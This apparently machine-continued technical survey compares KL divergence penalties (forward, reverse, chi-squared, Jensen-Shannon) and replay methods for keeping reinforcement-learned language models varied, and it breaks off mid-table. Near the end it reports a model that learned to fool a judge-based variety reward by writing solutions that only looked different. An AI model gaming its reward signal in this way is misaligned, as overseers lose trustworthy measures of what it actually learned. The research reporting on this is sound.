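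### Experiments with the estimators

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with five responses per prompt and β from 0.05 to 1. They then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and, to see whether other skills changed, on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions.

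With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and high variance caused this. A more specific possible explanation is the weight that pushes rare responses further down. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at three of the four values of β, and Qwen was unstable at some, including β = 1. Using k1 in the loss applies no penalty on average, so a larger β only adds more noise.

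Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss trained stably, but k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on the science questions for Qwen, and 15.9% and 3.7% for Llama. In a shorter test with Qwen at β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues also put k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. Both versions also beat k3 in the loss alone, which suggests that the gradient mattered more than the choice of estimator.

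These results do not show that reverse KL is a better penalty than forward KL, because the comparison used equal values of β, which do not make the penalties equally strong. Scores fell as β rose, and in another experiment, on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs, training with no penalty did best. A penalty could therefore have scored higher only because it restrained the policy less at the same β.

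The training records support the mathematical result about GRPO. Shah and colleagues found that whole-response forward KL for Qwen stayed lower with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward. The policy also kept more variety, as measured by entropy.

Liu and colleagues obtained a different ranking. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 7,300 mathematics prompts, using only fresh samples and β = 0.5. The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent. The general benchmarks contain reasoning questions from science and other subjects.

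| Training | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss (reverse KL) | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss (forward KL) | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the theory predicts, k1 in the loss scored about the same as no penalty, but the 7-billion-parameter model drifted suddenly away from the reference model late in training, probably because of the added noise. The two working penalties, k2 and k3, removed much of the improvement and differed little by comparison. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference model and its rewards varied less. With k3, the larger model sometimes earned more reward early on but trained less smoothly.

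In theory, k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same average gradient, yet k2 scored slightly below k3 here, while k1 scored above k3 in the other study. One possible reason is the tenfold difference in β. Another is that the equivalence holds for whole responses, but a k2 loss computed token by token leaves out each token's effect on later ones. The reward placement that Shah and colleagues analyse includes that effect. The entropy results also differ between the studies. Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k2 than with k3 in the smaller model. Neither study establishes which direction of KL preserves more variety.

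Shah and colleagues also studied asynchronous training, in which the program updates the policy while older copies are still generating responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with β = 0.005 at three levels of delay on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to reach a target number. The runs were stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with the other two combinations or no penalty. Either form of KL may therefore be useful in asynchronous training even when the reward is hard to exploit.

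### Two ways to sample for forward KL

A program can estimate the forward KL gradient, −E_ref[∇log π], directly from responses sampled from the reference model before training. It mixes these responses into the training batches and raises their probability, as in supervised fine-tuning. *The Choice of Divergence* takes this approach. The stored responses never go out of date because the reference model does not change, and the program does not need to run that model during training for this term because log π_ref drops out of the gradient. However, the policy must process the additional responses, and a small stored set may bias it towards those particular texts.

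The alternative is to reuse the responses already sampled from the policy and weight each by 1/u, as k3 in the loss does. The estimate is correct on average as long as the policy gives every response some probability. With a realistic number of samples, however, it misses responses that the policy has effectively stopped producing.

Suppose the reference model gives an unusual solution 1% of the time, and training has reduced the policy's probability of giving it to one in a million. A stored set of 200 reference responses contains about two examples of the solution, and each counts as one ordinary training example. The solution appears only about once in a million samples from the policy, with a weight of 10,000. Nearly every update computed from the policy's samples therefore has no signal to restore the solution, and the rare update that does is very large. Liu and colleagues show that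 the variance of the weight 1 − 1/u is itself a chi-squared divergence, with the policy and the reference model swapped. This variance grows rapidly as the policy drops responses that the reference model still gives.

Token-level weights are less extreme but have the same weakness. If the unusual solution begins with an unusual first step, the policy rarely samples that step. A program could avoid sampling at that point by summing over the whole vocabulary, but it would have to store both models' probabilities for every possible next token. The penalty would then restore the first step's probability, but it would not affect the rest of the solution until the policy reached it again.

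Forward KL needs samples from the reference model to detect dropped responses, whereas chi-squared needs samples from the policy to detect promoted ones. The reference model seldom produces the responses that chi-squared penalises most. Suppose a reward hack has a reference probability of one in a million and the policy now gives it 10% of the time. Its ratio of policy to reference probability, u, is 100,000, and it contributes about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence. A few hundred samples from the reference model would almost certainly not include the hack, and if the other responses all have u = 0.9, the estimated divergence would be 0.01. In samples from the policy, the hack appears about once in ten responses.

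### The variance of chi-squared

Even with samples from the policy, chi-squared over whole responses is very noisy. For a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability ratio of 1.05, log u is about 9.8 and u is about 17,300. With β = 0.01, reverse KL subtracts about 0.1 from the reward, forward KL subtracts about 0.01, and half chi-squared subtracts about 173. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this single response would dominate the batch. If half the tokens had a ratio of 1.05 and half had a ratio of 0.95, u would be 0.78 and half chi-squared would add about 0.002 to the reward.

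For independent tokens, KL adds up over the response, while one plus the chi-squared divergence multiplies. If a response has 200 such tokens, each with a KL of 0.05, its total KL is 10. If each token instead has a chi-squared divergence of 0.05, the total is 1.05²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 17,300. A chi-squared penalty coefficient that works for short responses can therefore be far too large for long ones.

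The penalty is partly meant to produce large weights. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.01, u never exceeds 101 under the optimal policy, so a policy with u = 17,300 is much too far from the reference. However, a ratio of 101 over 200 tokens is an average increase of only about 2.3% per token, and ordinary training can easily overshoot that.

Clipping is the simplest remedy. Chiang and colleagues clip the log-ratio where necessary before computing the penalty, to prevent numerical overflow. If the penalty is in the reward and the program caps u at 100, every response above the cap is still penalized, with the same weight of 99. But if the capped expression is in the loss, its derivative above the cap is zero, so the penalty has no effect on the responses with the largest u.

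Computing chi-squared per token avoids the multiplication. In the example, each token has a weight of 0.05, and the weights add up to 10. This makes training much more manageable but changes the penalty. A response can become thousands of times more probable without any token having a large ratio, so the limit on u in the chi-squared optimum no longer applies to whole responses.

Some penalties have inherently limited weights. The Jensen-Shannon weight has an upper limit but no lower one. Liu and colleagues also discuss the penalty used for the MiniMax-01 model, whose weight is the difference π − π_ref, so it always lies between −1 and 1. This weight only makes sense for individual tokens, because the probabilities of long responses are so small that their difference is practically zero.

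The ratio can also be estimated with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the policy's responses from the reference model's. If the classifier is ideal and trained on equal numbers of each, the probability d it gives that a response came from the policy satisfies d/(1 − d) = u. Language models already provide u directly, so the only possible gain is a smoother estimate. The classifier would also be least reliable for responses that appear in only one of the two samples, which matter most for these penalties.

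### Warning signs in training logs

The penalty can fail while the reward keeps rising. In the 7-billion-parameter run with k1 in the loss, the reward stayed close to that of the run without a penalty, but the distance from the reference model jumped. Developers can detect this by plotting reverse KL beside the reward. They cannot tell from the plot which penalty is active, because the logged value of k3 estimates reverse KL even when its gradient is that of forward KL.

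The average of 1/u over fresh policy samples should be close to 1, and the average of k3 minus the average of k1 equals this average minus 1. If k3 stays well below k1, the samples are probably missing responses that the reference model still gives. Liu and colleagues give an extreme example in which half of the reference model's probability is on responses the policy never samples. The average of 1/u is then 0.5, and k3 averages 0.19 although the true reverse KL is 0.69. The check works better for tokens than for long responses, where a few very rare samples can account for most of the average.

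A clearly negative average of k1 over a large batch is another warning, because reverse KL cannot be negative. It often means that the samples came from an older policy or that the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. For chi-squared, the most useful additions to the log are the largest ratio in each batch, the share of the total penalty that comes from a single response, and the fraction of ratios that reach the cap. For forward KL, developers can keep a fixed set of reference responses out of training and track the average of −log π on them. If it rises steadily, the policy is becoming less likely to give responses that the reference model gives, even if the estimate from the policy's own samples looks stable.

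## Choosing a penalty to keep outputs varied

Several studies found more varied outputs after replacing the reverse KL penalty. Most of these studies also changed the training data or the strength of the penalty, so it is hard to tell how much of the added variety came from changing the divergence.

### Swapping the divergence in preference training

Wang and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023. Their method, f-DPO, trains on preference pairs as DPO does, with β f′(u) standing in for the reward. If u_w is the probability ratio of the preferred response and u_l that of the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

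−log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the gap between the two implied rewards into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first response. Standard DPO uses the f′ of reverse KL, and changing the divergence requires replacing only f′. Wang and colleagues also tried α-divergences, a family that runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

Their first experiment trained GPT-2-large on IMDB film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with the other penalties in between. The second experiment used a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, and Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. For each test prompt, they sampled 25 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unscaled, and excluded the least likely tokens.

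| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Accuracy is the share of preference pairs that the trained model ranks correctly, so guessing would score 50%. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap in wording, and a lower value means more variety. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

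Forward KL produced the most variety, but its accuracy was only about four percentage points above chance. The model may have stayed varied mainly because it learned little from the preferences. This is plausible because, at equal β, forward KL requires a much smaller change in the model's probabilities to reach the same confidence in a preference. For example, at β = 0.1, the value from the film-review experiment, if the preferred response's probability has not changed, predicting the preference with 73% confidence requires making the rejected response 11 times less probable under forward KL and about 22,000 times less probable under reverse KL. A reverse KL run with a larger β might have reached a similar mix of low accuracy and high variety, but the table has only one run per divergence.

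The Jensen-Shannon penalty lowered accuracy on preference pairs by 0.4 points and added very little variety. But on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 as judge preferred its outputs to those from reverse KL, which suggests that accuracy on preference pairs is an incomplete measure of quality.

Sampling temperature affected these measures much more than the choice of divergence did. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4, which makes unlikely words more probable, increased the reverse KL model's distinct-2 score from 0.151 to 0.657. Switching to forward KL at temperature 1 increased it only to 0.210. At temperature 1.4, forward KL still scored higher than reverse KL, at 0.708, but Jensen-Shannon scored slightly lower, at 0.644.

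### Rehearsing problems the model can already solve

Long Li, Zhijian Zhou and colleagues made a more ambitious case for forward KL in *The Choice of Divergence* (ICLR 2026). Their method for RLVR is called DPH-RL, short for Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL.

Before training, the starting model answers every prompt eight times and a program checks the answers. Prompts that the model nearly always solves (at least six times for Llama, seven for Qwen) go into one set, and the rest go into another. The model then writes one more answer to each prompt in the first set. The program stores this answer if it is correct and otherwise removes the prompt from the set.

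The model trains on the harder prompts with reward alone, and on the nearly solved ones with only a divergence loss on the stored answers. Li and colleagues reason that a penalty on hard prompts would hinder finding solutions, while training for more reward on easy prompts could damage what the model already does well. Each update combines 2,048 fresh responses to hard prompts with 256 stored answers.

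With forward KL, the loss is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the stored correct answers. With Jensen-Shannon, the loss is half the function given earlier for that divergence, evaluated on the same answers.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to turn questions about a database into SQL queries. Training used the Bird dataset, with 6,710 harder prompts and 2,248 nearly solved ones. The tests covered Bird, Spider (a second SQL dataset with different databases), and mathematics, which was not part of the training. "Greedy" accuracy scores a single answer built from the most probable token at each step. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six test sets, with k between 8 and 64. All results are percentages.

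| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
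| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

Forward and reverse KL scored almost the same on Bird. On data outside the training set, forward KL beat reverse KL by 5.1 points on Spider and by 12.5 on mathematics, where it kept the starting model's average. But every method in the table had a lower pass@16 than the starting model on both SQL datasets.

Two small test sets inflate the mathematics gap between forward and reverse KL. The model trained with forward KL solved 14 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 38 of the 40 in AMC 2023, while the model trained with reverse KL solved 7 and 29. The average gap on the other four sets is still large, at 7.3 points.

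Results from training on mathematics were less clear. For Llama, average pass@k was 55.1 before training, 49.6 with reverse KL and 54.4 with forward KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 65.4 before training, 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen-Shannon. All of forward KL's lead over reverse KL on Qwen comes from five of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Their averages on the other five test sets are identical.

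Li and colleagues also trained OmniSQL-32B, a larger model specialised in SQL. Pass@16 on Bird was 79.8 before training, 78.8 with GRPO, 80.8 with forward KL and 81.9 with Jensen-Shannon. On Spider, both DPH-RL versions stayed within about half a point of the starting model's 93.6. They did not run reverse KL at this size, so the experiment supports the recipe as a whole but can't be used to rank the divergences.

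In a further test of variety, the team built a model that answered SQL questions in five styles, each with its own recognisable opening, then trained it further and sampled 32 answers per question. After GRPO with reverse KL, the model answered most questions in a single style, while after forward KL it still used several. If a correct query earns the same reward in any style, the optimal policy keeps the original proportions of styles under either direction of KL, so the loss of variety must come from the training process or from differences in how often each style succeeds.

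### Divergence or data

The reverse KL and forward KL runs differed in much more than their divergence. The reverse KL run applied reward and penalty together to all 8,958 prompts, and computed the penalty on the policy's own outputs. The forward KL run used only prompts that the model could nearly always solve, and only answers that a program had verified. It therefore used information that a plain penalty lacks about which of the reference model's answers are right. Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this amounts to experience replay, in which a model keeps practising stored examples while it learns new ones. Rehearsing correct answers could be expected to preserve skills regardless of what the loss is called.

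Their reverse KL baseline also follows the standard GRPO implementation, which produces a forward KL gradient. The experiment may therefore have compared two ways of using forward KL, one on the policy's own samples and the other on stored correct answers.

The coefficients also make the penalties hard to compare. Both KL runs used 0.01 and the Jensen-Shannon run used 0.2, but the penalties acted on different data and had different strengths. Li and colleagues varied the reverse KL coefficient and found that above 0.02 the model did no better on Bird than DAPO. This justifies their choice for Bird, but a stronger reverse KL penalty might have preserved more on Spider or in mathematics while doing worse on Bird.

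The effect of a KL penalty can depend strongly on its coefficient and on the task, so a test of one coefficient on one task is weak evidence of what the penalty can do. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a KL penalty at six coefficients with replay of verified solutions, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept the model about as varied as at the start and beat replay on pass@8, 82.5% to 79.7%. On MathIR, the same penalty again preserved more variety, but its pass@8 was 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for replay.

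The choice of checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, could also have favoured one method. Li and colleagues trained each SQL method three times and selected the model with the highest pass@16 on Bird, one of the scores they report, so the Bird figures are somewhat optimistic. The selection also affects the Spider results, because the reverse KL model's Spider score declined during training and so depends on how late the selected checkpoint was saved.

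The α-divergence runs are a better-controlled comparison because they used the same prompts, stored answers and coefficient (0.01) as the forward KL run. Pass@16 on Spider was 80.1 at α = 0.2, 82.5 at α = 0.5, 83.6 at α = 0.8 and 85.7 with forward KL (α = 1). Scores on Bird followed the same order over a smaller range. These results are evidence that the form of the loss matters when the data stay fixed.

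The trend may still be an effect of penalty strength. When the policy has become half as likely as the reference model to give a stored answer, the gradient that raises the answer's probability again has a weight of 0.37 at α = 0.2, 0.46 at α = 0.8 and 1 for forward KL. At equal coefficients, the weight for forward KL is therefore more than twice as large. Forward KL also keeps raising the probability of a stored answer after it has returned to its original value, whereas the other losses stop there. Testing the α-divergences at two or three times the coefficient would have shown whether the trend was more than an effect of strength.

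Another set of runs held the divergence fixed at Jensen-Shannon and changed which prompts received the loss.

| Prompts with the Jensen-Shannon loss | Number of prompts | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved 8 times out of 8 | 692 | 61.4 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 87.2 |
| At least 7 out of 8 | 1,529 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 87.2 |
| At least 6 out of 8 | 2,248 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
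| At least 5 out of 8 | 3,175 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 88.9 |
| All prompts ("Full Data") | 8,958 | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

The "Full Data" run applied both the reward and the divergence loss to every prompt. It was the only Llama run to exceed the starting model's pass@16 on Bird, but its greedy accuracy fell below GRPO's 58.5. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons: when the model solved a prompt only once in eight attempts, the correct answer is an unrepresentative sample of what the model writes, and the policy can satisfy both the reward and the loss by copying it. Across the table, pass@16 on Spider varies by 6.2 points among runs with the same divergence, more than the 5.1-point gap between the forward and reverse KL runs.

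The theorem in *The Choice of Divergence* doesn't settle which penalty to choose either. It gives a better lower bound on improvement for a policy that stays close to good stored answers. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence. The inequality holds for both directions of KL, so the same argument would work for reverse KL.

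### Studies that separate the two

*DyJR* (2026), by an overlapping team, includes a more direct test. Its method stores the policy's correct answers from the last eight training steps and applies a Jensen-Shannon loss to them. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and measured average accuracy on six test sets. It used two rules for choosing which answers to store. The first accepted only prompts on which all the current attempts succeeded, while the second started with those and added less reliable prompts until it had enough. The alternative to applying the Jensen-Shannon loss was training on the stored answers for reward again.

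| Which answers to store | Train for reward again | Jensen-Shannon loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only fully solved prompts | 30.1 | 30.4 |
| Most reliable first, then others | 32.6 | 34.1 |

The choice of storage rule changed the average by 2.5 to 3.7 points, and the choice of loss changed it by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Choosing the data mattered more than choosing the loss, which made much difference only when there were enough stored answers.

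With the better rule and the same coefficient, forward KL reached 32.5 and reverse KL 29.4, compared with 29.8 for GRPO without a penalty. The direction of KL did make a difference here, but each score comes from a single run at one coefficient, and the target was the recent policy instead of the original model. Jensen-Shannon with a fixed reference scored 31.7, so much of the method's advantage depended on refreshing the stored answers. These figures all measure accuracy, not variety.

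Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, tested forward KL without replay. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics and measured pass@1024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problem sets. Plain forward KL beat GRPO with reverse KL in three of the four comparisons, most clearly for the larger model on the 2025 set (80.0% against 65.7%). For the larger model on the 2024 set, forward KL scored 68.8%, compared with 74.4% for reverse KL and 77.7% for the untrained model. A second version, which also flattened the reference distribution where rewards were low, won three comparisons too, but lost a different one. Each set has about 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three percentage points.

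As Deng and colleagues argue, reverse KL in principle confines the policy to responses with positive probability under the reference model. But a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so the practical effect depends on how strongly the penalty discourages making rare responses more likely. Deng and colleagues' objective also includes an entropy bonus, which could raise pass@1024 by itself. Their estimate of forward KL is correct on average, but differentiating it in the loss gives the gradient of ½(log u)² averaged over the reference model's responses, not the gradient of forward KL. The advantage over reverse KL shrank when they allowed only a few samples per problem, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports better results with reverse KL on a smaller Qwen model.

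These experiments give good support to the claim that adding verified answers to problems the model already solves reduces the loss of pass@k and of unrelated skills during RLVR. Li and colleagues found this with two Llama tasks and a 32-billion-parameter model, and the gains over GRPO on Spider are too large to dismiss as noise. The evidence that forward KL or Jensen-Shannon works better than reverse KL on the same stored data is weaker, though the α-divergence runs and *DyJR* both support it. There is very little evidence that changing the direction of an ordinary penalty, applied to all prompts without replay, would have a similar effect.

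### What the measures of variety miss

Most of these studies infer variety from pass@k, overlap in wording or entropy. Each of these measures can improve while the model uses fewer ways of solving a problem.

Pass@k rises when a model becomes more reliable, even if it becomes less varied. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example with three equally correct answers. Under GRPO, chance differences in sampling grew until one answer had nearly all the probability, even when the three began equal. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high, so pass@k would not have shown the loss of variety. A fall in pass@k is more informative because it means the model no longer solves some problems in k attempts, but the cause could be forgetting or a narrower choice of methods.

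Distinct-n is the share of n-grams (sequences of n words) in a set of responses that are different from one another. It can rise with any variation in wording, even if the responses get worse, and a model that wrote random words would score extremely well. It also tends to fall as responses get longer, because common phrases recur. Two models can therefore differ in distinct-2 only because one writes longer answers.

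Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads probability over outputs, regardless of how much those outputs differ. A policy has the same entropy, log 8 or about 2.08, whether it gives equal probability to eight rewordings of one proof or to eight different proofs. The token-level entropy that developers usually record is an even less direct measure of variety in solution methods. In *DyJR*, adding a standard entropy bonus to GRPO left average accuracy practically unchanged, at 29.7 against 29.8. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) describes an extreme case in image generators, in which policy entropy stayed constant while the images became much more alike, because a fixed noise schedule determined the entropy.

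Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for mathematics in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different point of view, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators compared 80 pairs of solutions. Each pair received two labels, which agreed for 80% of the pairs. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, matched the final human labels on 85%.

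The common measures often didn't match people's judgments. Correct solutions to the same problem shared a median of 61% of their words whatever the approach, because they restate the same conditions and present the answer in the same format. Light rewording was enough to make two solutions with the same approach score as more different than two with different approaches. Lee and colleagues tested five measures, including n-gram distance, Self-BLEU and a count of distinct equations. All five could usually distinguish a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

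The difference matters in training. Lee and colleagues counted the different approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem, and measured pass@32 on a separate set of olympiad problems. One of the methods they tested, DIVER, adds a reward for variety, which in their tests meant variety in wording.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@32 (%) | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.5 | 1.96 |
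| GRPO | 71.7 | 1.76 |
| DIVER, rewarding varied wording | 72.2 | 1.52 |

Pass@32 rose while the number of approaches fell, and the reward for varied wording made that number fall further. In the 3-billion-parameter model, about 81% of the gain in textual variety later in DIVER's training came from more varied wording within the same approach. None of these runs compared divergences, so they do not contradict the DPH-RL results, but they do mean that DPH-RL's pass@k scores cannot show whether the model kept more ways of solving problems. The five-style SQL test measures this more directly, but it identifies a style by its opening words, so a model could keep the different openings and write the same query after each one.

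*DyJR* counts strategies more directly, using 16 responses to each of 50 mathematics problems. An AI judge found at least two strategies on 78% of the problems before training, on 12% after GRPO, and on 58% with the replay method. The count includes coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, and the comparison did not include a reverse or forward KL model. With little extra work, future studies could run this test on models that differ only in their divergence.

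A judge that works for evaluation may fail as a reward. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for approaches that a Qwen judge counted as different, that judge's count fell by 18% during training, while an independent GPT judge's count fell by 38%. The model had learned to write solutions that looked different to the Qwen judge. It ended with fewer approaches than a model trained with plain GRPO, according to the GPT judge's count.

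### What to copy, and what it costs

The most useful part of DPH-RL for a practitioner is the replay. Li and colleagues recommend the Jensen-Shannon version with a coefficient of 0.2, applied only to prompts that the starting model solves in all eight attempts, with all eight answers kept. In the Llama experiment, only 692 prompts met this condition, and the method beat GRPO and DAPO on every score in both SQL tests. Removing these prompts from the reward-based part of training has little effect on learning, because a prompt provides no training signal for GRPO when all its responses earn the same reward.

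The forward KL version, with a coefficient of 0.01, is even simpler to add because, unlike the Jensen-Shannon version, it does not need the reference model's stored probabilities. It applies only to the stored answers, so a team can add it and keep its existing reverse KL penalty on fresh responses. Comparing that combination with replay alone would show whether the reverse KL penalty still contributes anything.

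The main extra computation is generating eight answers to each of 8,958 prompts before training. These roughly 72,000 responses are about a sixth of the 430,000 that the Llama SQL run then generated for its harder prompts over four passes through the data. During training, the 256 stored answers add an eighth to the number of responses in each update, but omitting the reference model saves memory and computation. *DyJR* avoids the initial sampling by storing answers as training produces them, and it uses the same ratio of one stored answer to eight new ones. It kept at most about 1,600 answers after the early steps, and each update took about as long as with plain GRPO.

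The method depends on a reliable checker and a starting model that can already solve a fair number of the prompts. On a very hard dataset, there may be too few examples to rehearse. Lowering the threshold supplies more, but the "Full Data" run suggests that lowering it too far reduces accuracy on the first attempt. That may be acceptable when a program checks many attempts and keeps the best, but probably not when users see only one answer.

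For preference training, f-DPO with Jensen-Shannon requires changing one line of the loss, and it reduced accuracy very little in the 2023 experiment. It also increased variety very little, so raising the sampling temperature and checking quality is an easier first step. With any method, a team can repeat the strategy count from *DyJR* before and after training, using 800 responses and a judge model, as long as the judge isn't used to compute the reward.

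## Why changing the direction of KL may not keep outputs varied

The best results for forward KL come from methods that also rehearse correct answers, such as the one in *The Choice of Divergence*. The case for a forward KL penalty alone rests mostly on the textbook rule that forward KL covers modes. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that the rule applies, arguing that the optimal policy under either direction of KL can be varied or collapsed, depending mainly on the penalty coefficient and the differences in reward. But real training often ends far from the optimal policy, and forward KL seems to help most before training reaches it.

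### What a forward KL penalty pulls the model towards

With the standard penalty, reward minus penalty equals a constant minus β KL(π‖π*), where π* is the optimal policy. Training therefore minimises a reverse KL towards the fixed target π*. Lambert notes that this holds only when the objective includes the penalty, which many RLVR runs leave out.

One might expect a forward KL penalty to minimise forward KL towards some other fixed target h, in which case the textbook rule would apply. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no such target exists. Raising π(y) slightly reduces KL(h‖π) at a rate of h(y)/π(y), and it raises the penalised objective at a rate of R(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y). The two gradients point the same way only if these rates agree for every response, up to a scale factor and an added constant. The simplest choice of scale gives

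h(y) = π_ref(y) + π(y) · (R(y) − R̄)/β

where R̄ is the policy's current average reward. Since h contains π, the target moves whenever the policy does. It stays fixed only in the trivial case where every response earns the same reward.

The π_ref term pulls the policy towards everything the reference model writes, good or bad. The reward term reinforces above-average responses in proportion to how often the policy already gives them, so it barely reinforces a good response that the policy rarely writes. When β is small, the reward term usually outweighs the π_ref term until the policy's responses earn nearly equal rewards.

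### One peak or several

GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with 100 possible responses and two separate peaks in the reward, at 0.75 and 1. The reference model gave the lower-reward peak more probability, with log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. Under reverse KL, two responses end up equally probable when

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

This predicts a tie at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the trained policies did switch from one peak to the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Forward KL also produced policies with several peaks at some coefficients.

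The useful range of β can be narrow. By the same formula, the higher-reward response is 22 times more probable than the other at β = 0.05, and about ten billion times more probable at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example with β = 0.001, a common value in practice. If two responses have the same reference probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward response becomes e¹⁰⁰ times more probable than the other, which they put at 2.6 × 10⁴³.

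*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse", but only in the sense that every action keeps a nonzero probability. A response that is 10⁴³ times less probable than another meets that condition, but nobody would ever see it.

The figure applies to reverse KL only. If the same two responses each have a reference probability of 0.5, the forward KL optimum at β = 0.001 gives the better one a probability of 99.5% and the other 0.5%, a ratio of about 200. With a half chi-squared penalty, the weaker response has zero probability. A user who sees one answer would notice little difference between these policies, but in 1,024 attempts the forward KL policy would have a 99% chance of producing the weaker response at least once. Pass@k at very large k could therefore be higher for forward KL even when nearly all its outputs are alike.

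### Changing the reward instead

If correct answers earn the same reward, neither direction of KL makes a rare one more common relative to the others. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks an anchor z from each batch, the good answer with the highest reference probability. Every answer whose reward reaches a chosen threshold then receives

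R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

and other answers keep their original reward. The bonus cancels the reference model's preference among good answers. With a standard solution at 9%, an unusual one at 1% and β = 0.1, the unusual solution's reward rises from 1 to 1.22, and the optimal policy under reverse KL gives each about 50%.

The cancellation is exact only for reverse KL. Under forward KL, the same rewards would make the optimum overshoot and give the unusual solution about 88% of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report an even spread under both penalties in their simulation, but overshoot is still worth checking for when combining MARA with forward KL. They also describe a version that assigns the anchor's reward and reference probability to every good answer. If the forward KL penalty uses those substituted probabilities, its optimum is also an even spread.

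In their first language-model test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the runs with a plain KL penalty collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. Many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often. With either direction of KL, MARA matched the plain penalty's correctness and produced more varied outputs.

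This collapse is more complete than the theory predicts. The optimal policy should keep the starting model's proportions of 1s and 2s, so producing only one number is not optimal unless the starting model already produced almost only that number. Something in the training process must have removed the other number.

In the second test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 chat prompts with a learned reward model. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate set and scored the answers with a different reward model. RLOO, one of the baselines, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. "Distinct answers" estimates how many of the ten differ in substance.

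| Training | Held-out reward | N-gram variety | Semantic variety | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
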